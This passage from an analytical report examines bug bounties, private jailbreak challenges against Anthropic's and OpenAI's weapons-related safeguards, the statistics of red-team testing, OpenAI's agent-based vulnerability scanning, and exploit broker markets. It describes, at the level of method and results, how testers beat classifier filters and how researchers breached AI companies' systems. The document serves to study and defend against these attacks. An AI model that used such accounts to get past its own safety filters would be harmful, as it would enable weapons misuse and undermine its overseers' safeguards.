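The researchers began with OpenAI's community forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse, and lets people sign in with their OpenAI accounts. They started examining the software on 23 July and used a flaw in one of its components to take control of the forum early on 25 July. A second flaw, in OpenAI's own sign-in system, made it possible to reach ChatGPT accounts from the forum. They say that anyone who logged in to the forum could have lost control of their account, along with any email, Slack or GitHub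 accounts connected to it.

Hacktron sent OpenAI a report through Bugcrowd between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC that day. Several hours later the researchers entered the employees' accounts and used one to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code, proving they could reach it. They added this to their report, contacted friends at OpenAI, and stopped testing at about 15:30. At 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first report, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side. The researchers also told Discourse, which had a fix ready two days later and published an advisory the day after that.

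On 1 September OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. It said its bounty programme had explicitly excluded testing of the forum, and wrote: "The award recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse." Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* describes the researchers as working under OpenAI's bounty programme, but by OpenAI's account the programme covered only part of their work.

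OpenAI had good reasons for the distinction. It could not authorise an attack on Discourse's machines, and a large reward would encourage others to break into its suppliers' systems. But the researchers say they needed control of the forum to test whether the sign-in flaw existed. OpenAI therefore paid for the finding but disavowed the method used to reach it. An attacker would have ignored the programme's limits, so OpenAI benefited from learning about a route that its rules barred researchers from testing. OpenAI and Discourse could do better by agreeing on a test copy of the forum, with the same sign-in system and invented accounts, and putting it in scope.

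Paying by severity can also tempt finders to go further than they need to. The researchers entered the employees' accounts after sending their first report, to show the flaw's practical impact. If they hadn't, OpenAI might have thought the flaw less serious and paid less for it. Developers usually tell finders to go only as far as they must to prove a flaw, but pay more for proof of greater damage. OpenAI's new bonus for demonstrating impact may strengthen this temptation. The company could reduce it by letting a finder stop early, having its own staff check how far the flaw reaches, and basing the payment on what the staff find.

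Whether $6,500 was too little depends on the comparison. At a hypothetical rate of $1,000 per person per day, three people working for three days would have cost $9,000, not counting months of earlier research on AI companies. Hacktron also gained publicity, which is worth more to a company that sells security services than to a student. The award matches the old reward in OpenAI's one-click example, so it may have been the usual rate for reporting an account takeover flaw. OpenAI had already paid $6,500 for one report in April 2023. Hacktron missed the new rates because it received its award 62 days before they were announced, outside the 30-day period for back-payment.

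### Three prices for exposed chats

Awards for flaws that expose private chats have also varied. In 2025 Meta paid Sandeep Hodkasia $10,000 for a flaw that let anyone see other people's private prompts to Meta AI and its answers, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025).

In October 2026 OpenAI paid Parameter, a security company, $5,000 for reporting a flaw in ChatGPT. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) explains that if a user opened a shared link, an attacker could read their entire chat history and act from their account. OpenAI received the report on 18 October, raised its priority from P2 to P1 three days later, and had blocked the attack in the web version by 26 October. Parameter tested only its own accounts and found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against real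 users. Simon Willison, a software developer, thought the reward could be low given how much the flaw exposed. Parameter must have received the payment within the 30 days before the new rates, so it should qualify for back-payment if the reward would have been higher under those rates.

Uzonyi received $2,000, although OpenAI's platform also rated his report P1. He had been using ChatGPT normally when it produced what looked like another person's medical information. Reviewers first closed his report as not reproducible and treated a follow-up as a duplicate. They reopened the original report after a wider internal review found a technical fault that "occurred only in narrow conditions". Uzonyi writes that the information belonged to another user, but according to the same record, OpenAI did not confirm this, and the model could have invented the information.

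Some of these differences make sense. Anyone could use the flaw Hodkasia found in Meta AI without any action by the victim, whereas Parameter's attack required the victim to open a link. Uzonyi's fault arose only in narrow conditions, and he had no way to cause it deliberately. It is harder to explain why Parameter received half as much as Hodkasia for a flaw that also let an attacker act from the victim's account. OpenAI may have thought the link was a significant obstacle, or Meta may simply pay more, but three cases are too few to tell.

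Uzonyi's experience also shows why *a* belongs in the finder's inequality, since he had to persist through a rejection before he received anything. An outsider cannot tell a leaked medical record from an invented one, but the developer can search its own files for the text. Uzonyi proposes that someone with access to the records do this before anyone closes such a report. The search would take a little staff time and give finders more reason to trust that a sound report will be rewarded.

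### Whether a reward should match the harm prevented

Willison's complaint about Parameter's reward reflects a common view that the developer should pay in proportion to the damage a finder prevents. Paying this way treats the finder fairly and directs effort towards the flaws that could hurt the most people. But a report prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw in time to use it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox bounties, values a report partly by the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the developer's own experts did.

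Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker could do $100 million of damage with a flaw, and that without the report there was a 2% chance of an attacker finding it before the developer did. The report is then worth $2 million to everyone concerned, more than 11 times OpenAI's largest advertised reward. If the chance was only 0.1%, because the developer's staff were about to check the same code, the report is worth $100,000. Nobody can measure that chance well for a single flaw, so a developer that tried to pay the full value could easily be wrong by a factor of 20.

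The cost is a serious objection for a small company. A start-up that paid $2 million for one report might have no money left for engineers to fix other flaws. A company of OpenAI's size could pay a few hundred thousand dollars and still fund those repairs. Developers may also undervalue flaws because much of the harm falls on other people. When strangers read a user's chats, the user suffers any embarrassment or fraud, while the developer loses some customers and perhaps a lawsuit. A reward based only on the developer's losses will therefore tend to be too low.

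Very large rewards could also corrupt a developer's own staff. An engineer who notices a flaw worth $2 million has a reason to tell a friend outside the company and split the money. Excluding employees from the bounty would not prevent this, because the friend's report would look like any other. An engineer could even introduce the flaw on purpose. The danger is slight at $5,000 but hard to ignore when one report pays more than several years' salary. If large awards come out of their own department's budget, reviewers have a reason to rate flaws as less severe to save money.

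The developer can pay less than a report is worth largely because it is the only lawful buyer for most flaws in its service. If the missing check Mira found is in ChatGPT, she cannot sell it to Google, and selling it to someone who wants to read strangers' files would probably be a crime. Wang and colleagues note that brokers tend to offer far more than bounties, but for a much narrower range of flaws. Some faults in model behaviour do have a second lawful buyer. 0DIN publishes prices for flaws in several companies' models, including $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards and $5,000 for planting harmful material in the data it uses. Those prices are too low to give finders much bargaining power, and they don't help someone who finds a flaw in a service's login system.

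Developers compete for finders who have not started searching. A professional can spend the next month on Google, OpenAI or Meta, and will probably choose the company that offers the best return. Some of the productive newcomers in Google's study may have come from other companies' programmes. Once the professional has found a flaw, it is too late to spend that month on another company, and the developer could pay less than it advertised. OpenAI reserves the right to decide the amount of each safety reward, and Google's reviewers decide how much of the published maximum a report earns. The best finders will keep searching only if they expect those decisions to be fair, so a developer that underpays one finder to save a few thousand dollars may lose reports from many others.

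## Testing in-house and by invitation

Professional finders choose which company to work on, so a developer with an open bounty cannot know whether anyone skilled will look at a particular system in a given month. The developer also cannot ask the public to attack a product it has not released. Developers therefore arrange other tests.

The simplest way for developers to test a system is to use their own staff, which Longpre and Appel call first-party testing. Hiring a firm to do it is second-party testing. OpenAI works with outside red teams, which attack a system on its owner's behalf, and asks them to get past all of OpenAI's defences, as a well-funded attacker might. Third-party testers, such as Mira, have no contract with the developer.

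Anthropic and OpenAI also run private bounties, which fall between hired and independent testing. The developer picks outsiders from a pool of applicants and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). These testers choose their own methods and earn money only for results, as in an open bounty, but they are not allowed to discuss what they find.

### What a developer gains from privacy

A private programme can test a safeguard before its release. Anthropic's *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) invited researchers to attack an undeployed system for preventing misuse. If they broke it, Anthropic could repair it before any attacker saw it.

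A developer can also tell invited testers more. Anthropic gave testers from the US and British governments' AI institutes direct access to its filters' scores so that they could refine their attacks. It kept in daily contact with them at critical times and reports that long collaborations uncover more complex flaws than single tests do. Mira could not expect the same help, because an attacker posing as a finder could use the scores to refine real attacks.

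Secrecy matters most for jailbreaks that concern biological or chemical weapons. Developers exclude these jailbreaks from their open programmes, partly because there is no complete fix. A non-disclosure agreement at least keeps a working jailbreak off social media while engineers look for a defence.

Developers also hope that testing by invitation will bring fewer useless reports. Anthropic (2025) said it kept its May 2025 round invite-only to give participants timely feedback. But software can do much of the sorting when every participant answers the same questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge in which the company had Claude compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards. This automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes. For jailbreaks, then, the danger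 of the findings is a better reason to keep testing private than the number of reports.

### Why in-house testing may not be enough

In *Position*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue for testing by outsiders. The paper has 34 authors from software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy. They argue that flaws often transfer between AI systems, so a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. Many researchers who find such a flaw never report it, or tell only one of the affected developers.

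One of their three proposals is a standard flaw report with agreed rules of conduct for testers. The report would identify the system, the time of the test, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For bad output, it would also state how often the output appears, which OpenAI's staff need to know to apply their 50% threshold for hijacked agents.

They also want developers to run disclosure programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, accept anonymous reports and offer safe harbour. Finally, they propose shared infrastructure for passing reports on, which Longpre and Appel describe as a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to everyone who could act on it, set how long sensitive flaws stay secret and eventually inform the public.

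Private bounties deal poorly with jailbreaks that work on more than one company's models. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) forbids participants from disclosing a jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. A participant who notices that the same jailbreak works on ChatGPT therefore appears to need Anthropic's permission to warn OpenAI. Anthropic could solve this by adding a sentence to the agreement allowing participants to report such jailbreaks privately to other affected developers.

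Some of the paper's support comes from interested parties, since its authors include people from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell bounty programmes. But other authors work at Google and Microsoft, which would have to handle the additional reports.

Two break-ins in 2026 also support the argument. Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code through the software behind its community forum. Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, got into some of Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems through flaws in other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed, then its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. Both developers had security teams, and both intruders got in through software the developer had not written. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a developer's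 testers may well spend most of their time on the developer's own code.

Anthropic's staff noticed some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and they cut off its access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. This dispute shows why some developers prefer employees to outside finders, over whom they have less control.

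### Anthropic's jailbreak tests

Anthropic has published more about its private bounties than OpenAI has. Anthropic's bounties test its Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI filters that check what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. To build the filters, Anthropic starts with written principles about what to allow, such as recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. It then has Claude generate many examples of allowed and forbidden content and trains the filters on them.

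For the first test, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one, for a reward of up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype filters blocked too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic could not easily have deployed them.

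It then built a more practical version and tested it in-house with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack the new version, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and worked for about 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged one participant's jailbreak universal. It judged another's borderline because that participant had to supply parts of an answer and change the method between questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question without a universal method.

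Anthropic had promised $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first person to answer all eight questions by any means. It later decided to also pay the other two winners, which brought the total to $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts the winners as four teams, since two people shared the prize for the universal jailbreak. Averaged over all the testing, most of which was done by people who earned nothing, the total works out at about $15 an hour.

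Later rounds went back to invited participants. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports what they found in successive designs. The researchers, all at Anthropic, call a jailbreak high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions at least half as fully as a model without safeguards, and universal if it does so for all eight.

| Design of the filters | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
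|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads each reply together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious chats to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks against the separate filters took an average of 27 hours to find, by their finders' own estimates. The one against the combined filter took 100 hours. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on a newer design, which also uses signals from inside the model, without finding a universal jailbreak.

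The high-risk counts are weaker evidence of progress than they look. Participants found about half as many high-risk jailbreaks per attempt against the combined filter as against the separate ones. But if the two designs were equally easy to break, and each attempt had the same small chance of success, there would still be about a 25% chance that two or fewer of the 15 jailbreaks came from the smaller test. The designs also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues do not think this made much difference.

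Under its March 2026 rules, Anthropic's current programme pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Accepted applicants get free use of a model with the same filters as Anthropic's most advanced public model. The company also uses their attacks to check whether its monitoring detects them, which would be harder with attackers it did not know about. The rules do not include any results from the programme.

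Since the release of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has also accepted reports through HackerOne of jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It has drafted a scale for their severity, from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on the last criterion. This is reasonable as a measure of present danger, but an NDA can then lower a jailbreak's rating even though the model is just as easy to break.

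### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI opened its first private bounty on biological risks in July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set a similar challenge for GPT-5 that September, offering $25,000 for the first prompt that worked on all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts.

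OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) came next and offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer five questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. It covered the model only in the Codex Desktop app. OpenAI vetted the testers and put all their prompts, findings and communications under an NDA. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won the $25,000.

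OpenAI's rule that one prompt must unlock every answer makes the result easy to judge, but someone trying to make a weapon could just as well use five prompts that each unlock one answer. OpenAI allowed for this with its $10,000 prize for GPT-5. For GPT-5.5, it said only that it might pay smaller amounts for partial success.

Offering the full prize only to the first winner may also discourage testers. A tester who thinks someone else is about to win has little reason to spend another 50 hours on the problem. Anthropic pays for each new jailbreak, so its testers can keep earning after the first success, and the company learns more about how many ways there are to defeat its filters.

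### What finding nothing shows

If participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* an hour, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is *e*^(−3,000*r*). At a rate of one per 1,000 hours, this chance is *e*^(−3), or about 5%. Anthropic's first test therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than about one per 1,000 hours.

At the upper limit of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, 100,000 hours of attack would yield about 100. It is quite possible for a widely used service to face that much effort, which is 1,000 people spending 100 hours each. To be equally confident that the rate was below one per 100,000 hours, Anthropic would have needed about 300,000 hours without a success, 100 times as many as it had. The more recent test found none in 1,700 hours, which gives a weaker limit than the first test did, at about 1.8 per 1,000 hours.

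The public challenge is a useful check on this reasoning, but Anthropic ran it on a changed system and with different questions. The updated filters blocked fewer harmless requests and may have let more attacks through as a result. So the universal jailbreak found in the challenge does not show that the prototype had the same weakness. The failure to find one in 3,000 hours of earlier testing does not show that the prototype was stronger either, because at the public challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would be a 44% chance of finding none in that time.

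The challenge also gives reason to doubt that the rate is constant. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. If participants had put in the same effort every day at a constant rate of success, the chance of all four successes falling in those two days would have been under 1%. Participants probably learned as they went. Anthropic also announced the prizes on the third day, which may have attracted better testers or persuaded people to keep going.

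An hour of testing is worth more from some people than from others. The 183 people in the first test averaged about 16 hours each, while the later universal jailbreaks took 27 hours on average. Some people surely worked much longer than 16 hours, but many may have stopped before they had much chance of success. A team with automated tools can also try far more variations in an hour than a person typing by hand.

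Cunningham and colleagues report that bounty participants made 569,000 attempts against the cheaper two-stage filters without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the bounty then found several, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A customer who knew only the bounty's result would have trusted those filters too much.

Other differences make a real attack harder than the public challenge. Anthropic's grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could update them and investigate accounts that repeatedly set them off. But many attackers can use one universal jailbreak if its finder shares it, so the number of separate discoveries can understate the danger.

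### OpenAI's search of its own systems

A developer's own testers have a large advantage in finding conventional flaws because they can read the code. OpenAI is using AI to exploit that advantage in what it calls a Defense Factory. AI agents list the company's systems, scan them for possible flaws, try to reproduce each one in an isolated copy of the software, find the team responsible and prepare a fix. People review important changes before deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI's models also look for excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems. Hacktron used such a connection to get from the forum into ChatGPT.

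The Defense Factory grew out of an internal emergency campaign. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that more than 250 people worked on over 100 areas of its service and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Some of these may already have been known, since staff were also collecting existing findings into a shared list. The agents later marked 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% of findings in running software. After this check, OpenAI measured a false-positive rate of 0.81%.

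These figures suggest that the agents are good at discarding false alarms, but they do not measure how many flaws the agents missed, which matters more to users. OpenAI also does not give the total number of findings, so outsiders cannot work out how many real flaws the 19.5% represents. A flaw may be real even if it could not be reproduced, because some tests failed when the software lacked a component or had the wrong settings.

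OpenAI also found that some fixes its engineers had merged had not reached all its machines. It has since expanded its checks that fixes have been deployed.

In November 2026 OpenAI brought in Cathedral, the company that had got into Anthropic's systems. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences*, Cathedral's researchers will work with OpenAI's staff in the next campaign and use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. The previous campaign occupied a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers. Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026) reported that the partnership was still in preparation and that OpenAI had published no results.

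Cathedral may notice things that OpenAI's employees overlook, but its researchers could miss some of the same things if they rely on the same models. Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude in its work on OpenAI. OpenAI could ask Cathedral to use other companies' models too. OpenAI is also keeping its open bounty, which Help Net Security describes as a complement to the Defense Factory.

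### What outsiders can check

Participants in Anthropic's current jailbreak programme may tell people that it exists and that they take part, but they need permission to discuss the questions, filters, models or any jailbreak. A hospital deciding whether to rely on Claude can therefore confirm that Anthropic offers $35,000, but not how many people have tried to win it or have succeeded.

Developers use private tests to justify public decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic cited tests of earlier filters and recent tests by its staff and outside partners as evidence that its safeguards worked. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Outsiders can read the public forums too, but what they find may not establish whether a jailbreak worked. SecurityWeek reports that shortly after the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disputed claims that somebody had jailbroken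 it. Outsiders have trouble judging such disputes when they can't see the company's test questions or grading rules.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing bad news. It reported the universal jailbreak from the public challenge, and its researchers disclosed that experts had beaten the two-stage filters, although bounty participants could not. Those admissions make its favourable results easier to believe. But the company still decides what to publish, so readers cannot tell whether other tests went worse.

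*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the lack of a public record of which reports companies accept and reject. It reports that OpenAI's open safety bounty had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, with an average payment of $250 over the latest three months. The writer thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but notes that too few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be rejecting reports to save money. The number of rewards is hard to interpret without the number of reports, because six rewards from 20 reports would mean something different from six out of 2,000.

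A developer could publish such numbers without revealing any jailbreaks. Before each private round, it could announce the model, the type of question, the standard for success and a date for the results. On that date, it would report how many people took part, how long they spent, how many succeeded and whether their jailbreaks still worked. Anthropic released most of this three days after its public challenge ended. Participants who believed the published figures were wrong could have the right to show their evidence to a government institute.

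## Brokers, governments and criminals as rival buyers

Anthropic can make invited testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, but someone who finds a flaw outside its programmes has not signed one and may have other offers. Brokers, criminals and companies that make hacking tools for governments all buy flaws. Unlike the developer, these buyers benefit most from a flaw while it remains unfixed.

### Sales to government contractors

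Police forces and intelligence agencies buy from companies that legally make tools for breaking into phones and computers. These companies include Magnet Forensics, a Canadian firm with more than 6,000 public and private customers in 100 countries, and Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Such companies employ people to find flaws and turn them into exploits, and some also buy them from outsiders.

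Buyers of exploits take a considerable risk. As d'Antoine (2026) explains in *Introducing the Half-Day*, an essay for the security firm Margin Research, customers generally don't specify which exploits they want and can't inspect one before they pay for it. A full inspection would reveal the method and leave the customer little reason to pay. The seller could instead demonstrate the exploit by breaking into a phone the customer supplies, without explaining how. If the customer takes a long time to decide, the exploit may stop working.

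Customers also pay for exclusive access to an exploit. In 2016 the US firm Exodus Intelligence offered finders the chance of a quarterly bonus for keeping flaws secret, because a software company that learned of a flaw could fix it and make the exploit useless (Fortune, 2016).

The seller's main legal risk is a dispute over who owns the flaw. On 7 July 2026 Magnet sued a former contractor, Mario Del Gaudio, and a Spanish competitor, Paradigm Shift, in a US federal court. According to Antipov's *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть* (2026), Magnet alleges that Del Gaudio spent months on a flaw in the A12 and A13 chips used in iPhones, then gave the work to Paradigm Shift in breach of a confidentiality agreement. Paradigm Shift published research on the flaw in June. The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026) reports that both companies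 develop hacking tools for government customers.

Magnet complains that the publication drew Apple's attention to the flaw, and that a fix would make its tool far less valuable to customers. The theft is only an allegation, but the complaint shows how the business works, since Magnet's lawful product depended on Apple not fixing the flaw in its own customers' phones.

Sellers also have little control over whom a government targets. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received two text messages with links that promised secrets about detainees in the country's prisons. Citizen Lab's *Disarming a Cyber Mercenary, Patching Apple Zero Days* describes how he forwarded the messages to its researchers, who found that the links led to a series of iPhone zero-days.

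### Sales through brokers

Brokers usually don't tell the developer about the exploits they buy and resell. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, announced a $30 million buying programme in 2024. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* lists offers of $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for Chrome zero-days. The highest offer, $9 million, was for a set of exploits that takes over a phone through a text message without the victim tapping anything, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. In 2019 Crowdfense had offered at most $3 million.

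The seller may never learn who uses the exploit. When Crowdfense started an earlier programme with a budget of $10 million, it kept its investors secret. Vice reported that the company also left sellers responsible for complying with international export controls, under which some countries restrict the sale of certain zero-days. A finder could therefore break their own country's export law by selling to a broker that won't name its customers.

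Operation Zero, a Russian broker, is more open about where its exploits go. In 2023 it raised its offer for iPhone and Android exploit chains from $200,000 to as much as $20 million. An exploit chain is a set of exploits that together break every layer of a device's protection. The broker said the end user would be "a non-NATO country" and assured researchers that their work would not fall into the wrong hands, SecurityWeek reported.

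### Operation Zero and Peter Williams

On 24 February 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned the exploit broker Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. The announcement, which digicat reposted as *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale*, accuses Operation Zero of acquiring at least eight hacking tools made exclusively for the US government and selected allies, and of selling them to at least one unauthorised user. The Treasury says Operation Zero also tried to sell exploits to foreign intelligence agencies.

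One of the people under sanctions, Oleg Kucherov, is a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals with ransomware. The Treasury says he previously worked with Operation Zero. This gives finders reason to doubt that a broker's exploits go only to governments, though it does not prove that Operation Zero sold exploits to the gang.

Peter Williams stole the eight tools. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before joining a company that became part of Trenchant, and Lawfare reports that he had become general manager there by the time of his arrest. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes the thefts, which ran from April 2022 to August 2025. Williams copied the tools from his employer's secure network, encrypted them and sent them to the broker. He kept dealing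 with the broker even after the FBI interviewed him about the thefts.

Williams signed written contracts with the broker Operation Zero, which agreed to pay an initial sum for each sale and more for continuing support. Together the contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, but Williams received $1.3 million, about $162,500 per tool. He admitted that his employer lost $35 million, roughly 27 times what he was paid.

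He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced to 87 months in prison on the day the sanctions were announced. The court also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, and the U.S. Department of Justice lists a house, watches and jewellery among the forfeited property.

The sanctions make it riskier for anyone to sell to Operation Zero. Americans are generally forbidden to do business with it, and the Treasury can fine even those who do so unknowingly. Foreigners who deal with it risk sanctions themselves. But enforcement depends on finding the sale. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) accuses Zelenyuk of setting up a company in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), the official sanctions notice, lists a second exploit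 broker, Advance Security Solutions, founded in 2025 with addresses in Dubai and Tashkent.

### Criminal advertisements

Criminals sell exploits on hidden forums and in private chat groups. The seller describes what the exploit does but not how it works. Some forums hold the buyer's money until the buyer has tried the exploit, but neither side can go to court if the other cheats. Both also risk prosecution, and either could be dealing with an undercover police officer.

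BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, studied advertisements for zero-day exploits from January to October 2026. Of these, 32% targeted Microsoft's products and 15% targeted the website software WordPress, according to Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*. About a third of the exploits would let a buyer run code on someone else's machine, and 10% would expose confidential information.

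BI.ZONE's study probably covers only a few dozen advertisements. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) lists macOS among the products that appeared once, and Antipov gives macOS's share as 2%. If both are right, BI.ZONE counted between about 40 and 66 advertisements. A few more advertisements could noticeably change the smaller percentages.

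BI.ZONE could check 70% of the advertisements against public vulnerability records. By November, it had found no matching description for 77% of these, and nearly half of the unmatched ones dated from the first half of the year. Many of the flaws may still be unknown to the developers. But some sellers may have invented their exploits, and BI.ZONE offers no independent confirmation that the exploits worked.

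CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026) gives BI.ZONE's estimates of exploit prices among criminals. An exploit for a known flaw in a web application costs $500 to $10,000. Zero-days that affect corporate equipment, or that let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges on a machine, cost from $50,000 to $100,000 or more. The price falls as the seller offers the exploit to more buyers.

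BI.ZONE sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits if customers think the market is large. It may also have missed much of that market, because sellers are moving from forums to private channels and one forum advertisement closed within six hours.

### Advertised prices and actual payments

Google paid much less for a Chrome exploit chain than Crowdfense advertised. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reported in October that Google had paid XBOW, a security company, a $250,000 bounty for combining three unknown flaws into an attack that ran code on a Windows computer when the user loaded a web page. This is the largest bounty Google offers for a single Chrome report. Google has fixed all three flaws.

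| Buyer or market | Exploit | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Full Chrome chain | $250,000 | Paid to XBOW in 2026 |
| Crowdfense | Chrome zero-day | Up to $3 million | Advertised in 2024 |
| Crowdfense | Phone takeover by text message | Up to $9 million | Advertised in 2024 |
| Operation Zero | iPhone or Android chain | Up to $20 million | Advertised in 2023 |
| Operation Zero | Eight stolen tools | $1.3 million in total | US court case |
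| Criminal market | Zero-days for corporate equipment | $50,000 to $100,000 or more | BI.ZONE's estimate |
| Criminal market | Known web application flaws | $500 to $10,000 | BI.ZONE's estimate |

Large advertised prices attract finders and press coverage, but a broker pays nothing until it buys something, and it can reject whatever it is offered. Operation Zero paid Williams $162,500 per tool, less than 1% of its advertised maximum of $20 million. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because he sold parts of attacks rather than complete chains, and a thief has a weak bargaining position. Even so, the lower figure is a better guide to what someone might receive.

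Prices also depend heavily on the target. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* examined an archived price list from Nvwa, a defunct Chinese buyer. Nvwa listed much lower prices for flaws in equipment at the edge of a network than for flaws in users' devices. The price of an iPhone flaw is therefore a poor guide to what a flaw in a chat service would sell for.

### How long a flaw stays useful

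A buyer pays for the time during which an exploit works. At a hypothetical $10,000 a day, an exploit would be worth $300,000 to its owner if it lasted 30 days and $7 million if it lasted 700.

Exploits for installed software can keep working long after a fix is released. Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, works on iOS versions up to 17.2.1. Apple released version 17.3 in January 2024, but criminals were still using the kit in December 2025, about 700 days later, against people who hadn't updated. The dates come from The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits Across Five Chains* (2026).

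With a hosted service, an exploit stops working for everyone when the developer deploys a fix. OpenAI took about 14 hours from the first report to repair its side of the flaw that Hacktron used. An engineer could also remove a flaw by accident while rewriting the feature. If the chance of this is 1 in 30 every day, the exploit lasts 30 days on average but has about a 21% chance of failing within the first week. A buyer who pays $300,000 in advance could easily lose most of it.

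A flaw in a hosted service could still last for years if nobody notices it. But anyone exploiting it has to do so on the developer's machines, where every request may leave a record. A criminal who downloads a million conversations will probably attract attention sooner than a spy who reads three journalists' conversations.

The calculation also leaves out the data a buyer can copy on the first day. Years of stored chats may include medical questions, business plans and legal advice, and connected accounts may give access to a whole mailbox. The developer can stop further access but can't take back what the buyer has already copied. If the first day's data is worth $2 million, also an invented figure, the 30-day exploit is worth $2.3 million and the 700-day one $9 million, which is about four times as much rather than 23 times.

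A flaw's short life protects users less when one request can copy everything. Developers can reduce the value of a flaw by limiting how much a session can download, asking for a password again before an export, and letting users delete old chats permanently. They would still have to watch for attackers who work slowly enough to stay under the limit.

### Evidence that these markets reach AI services

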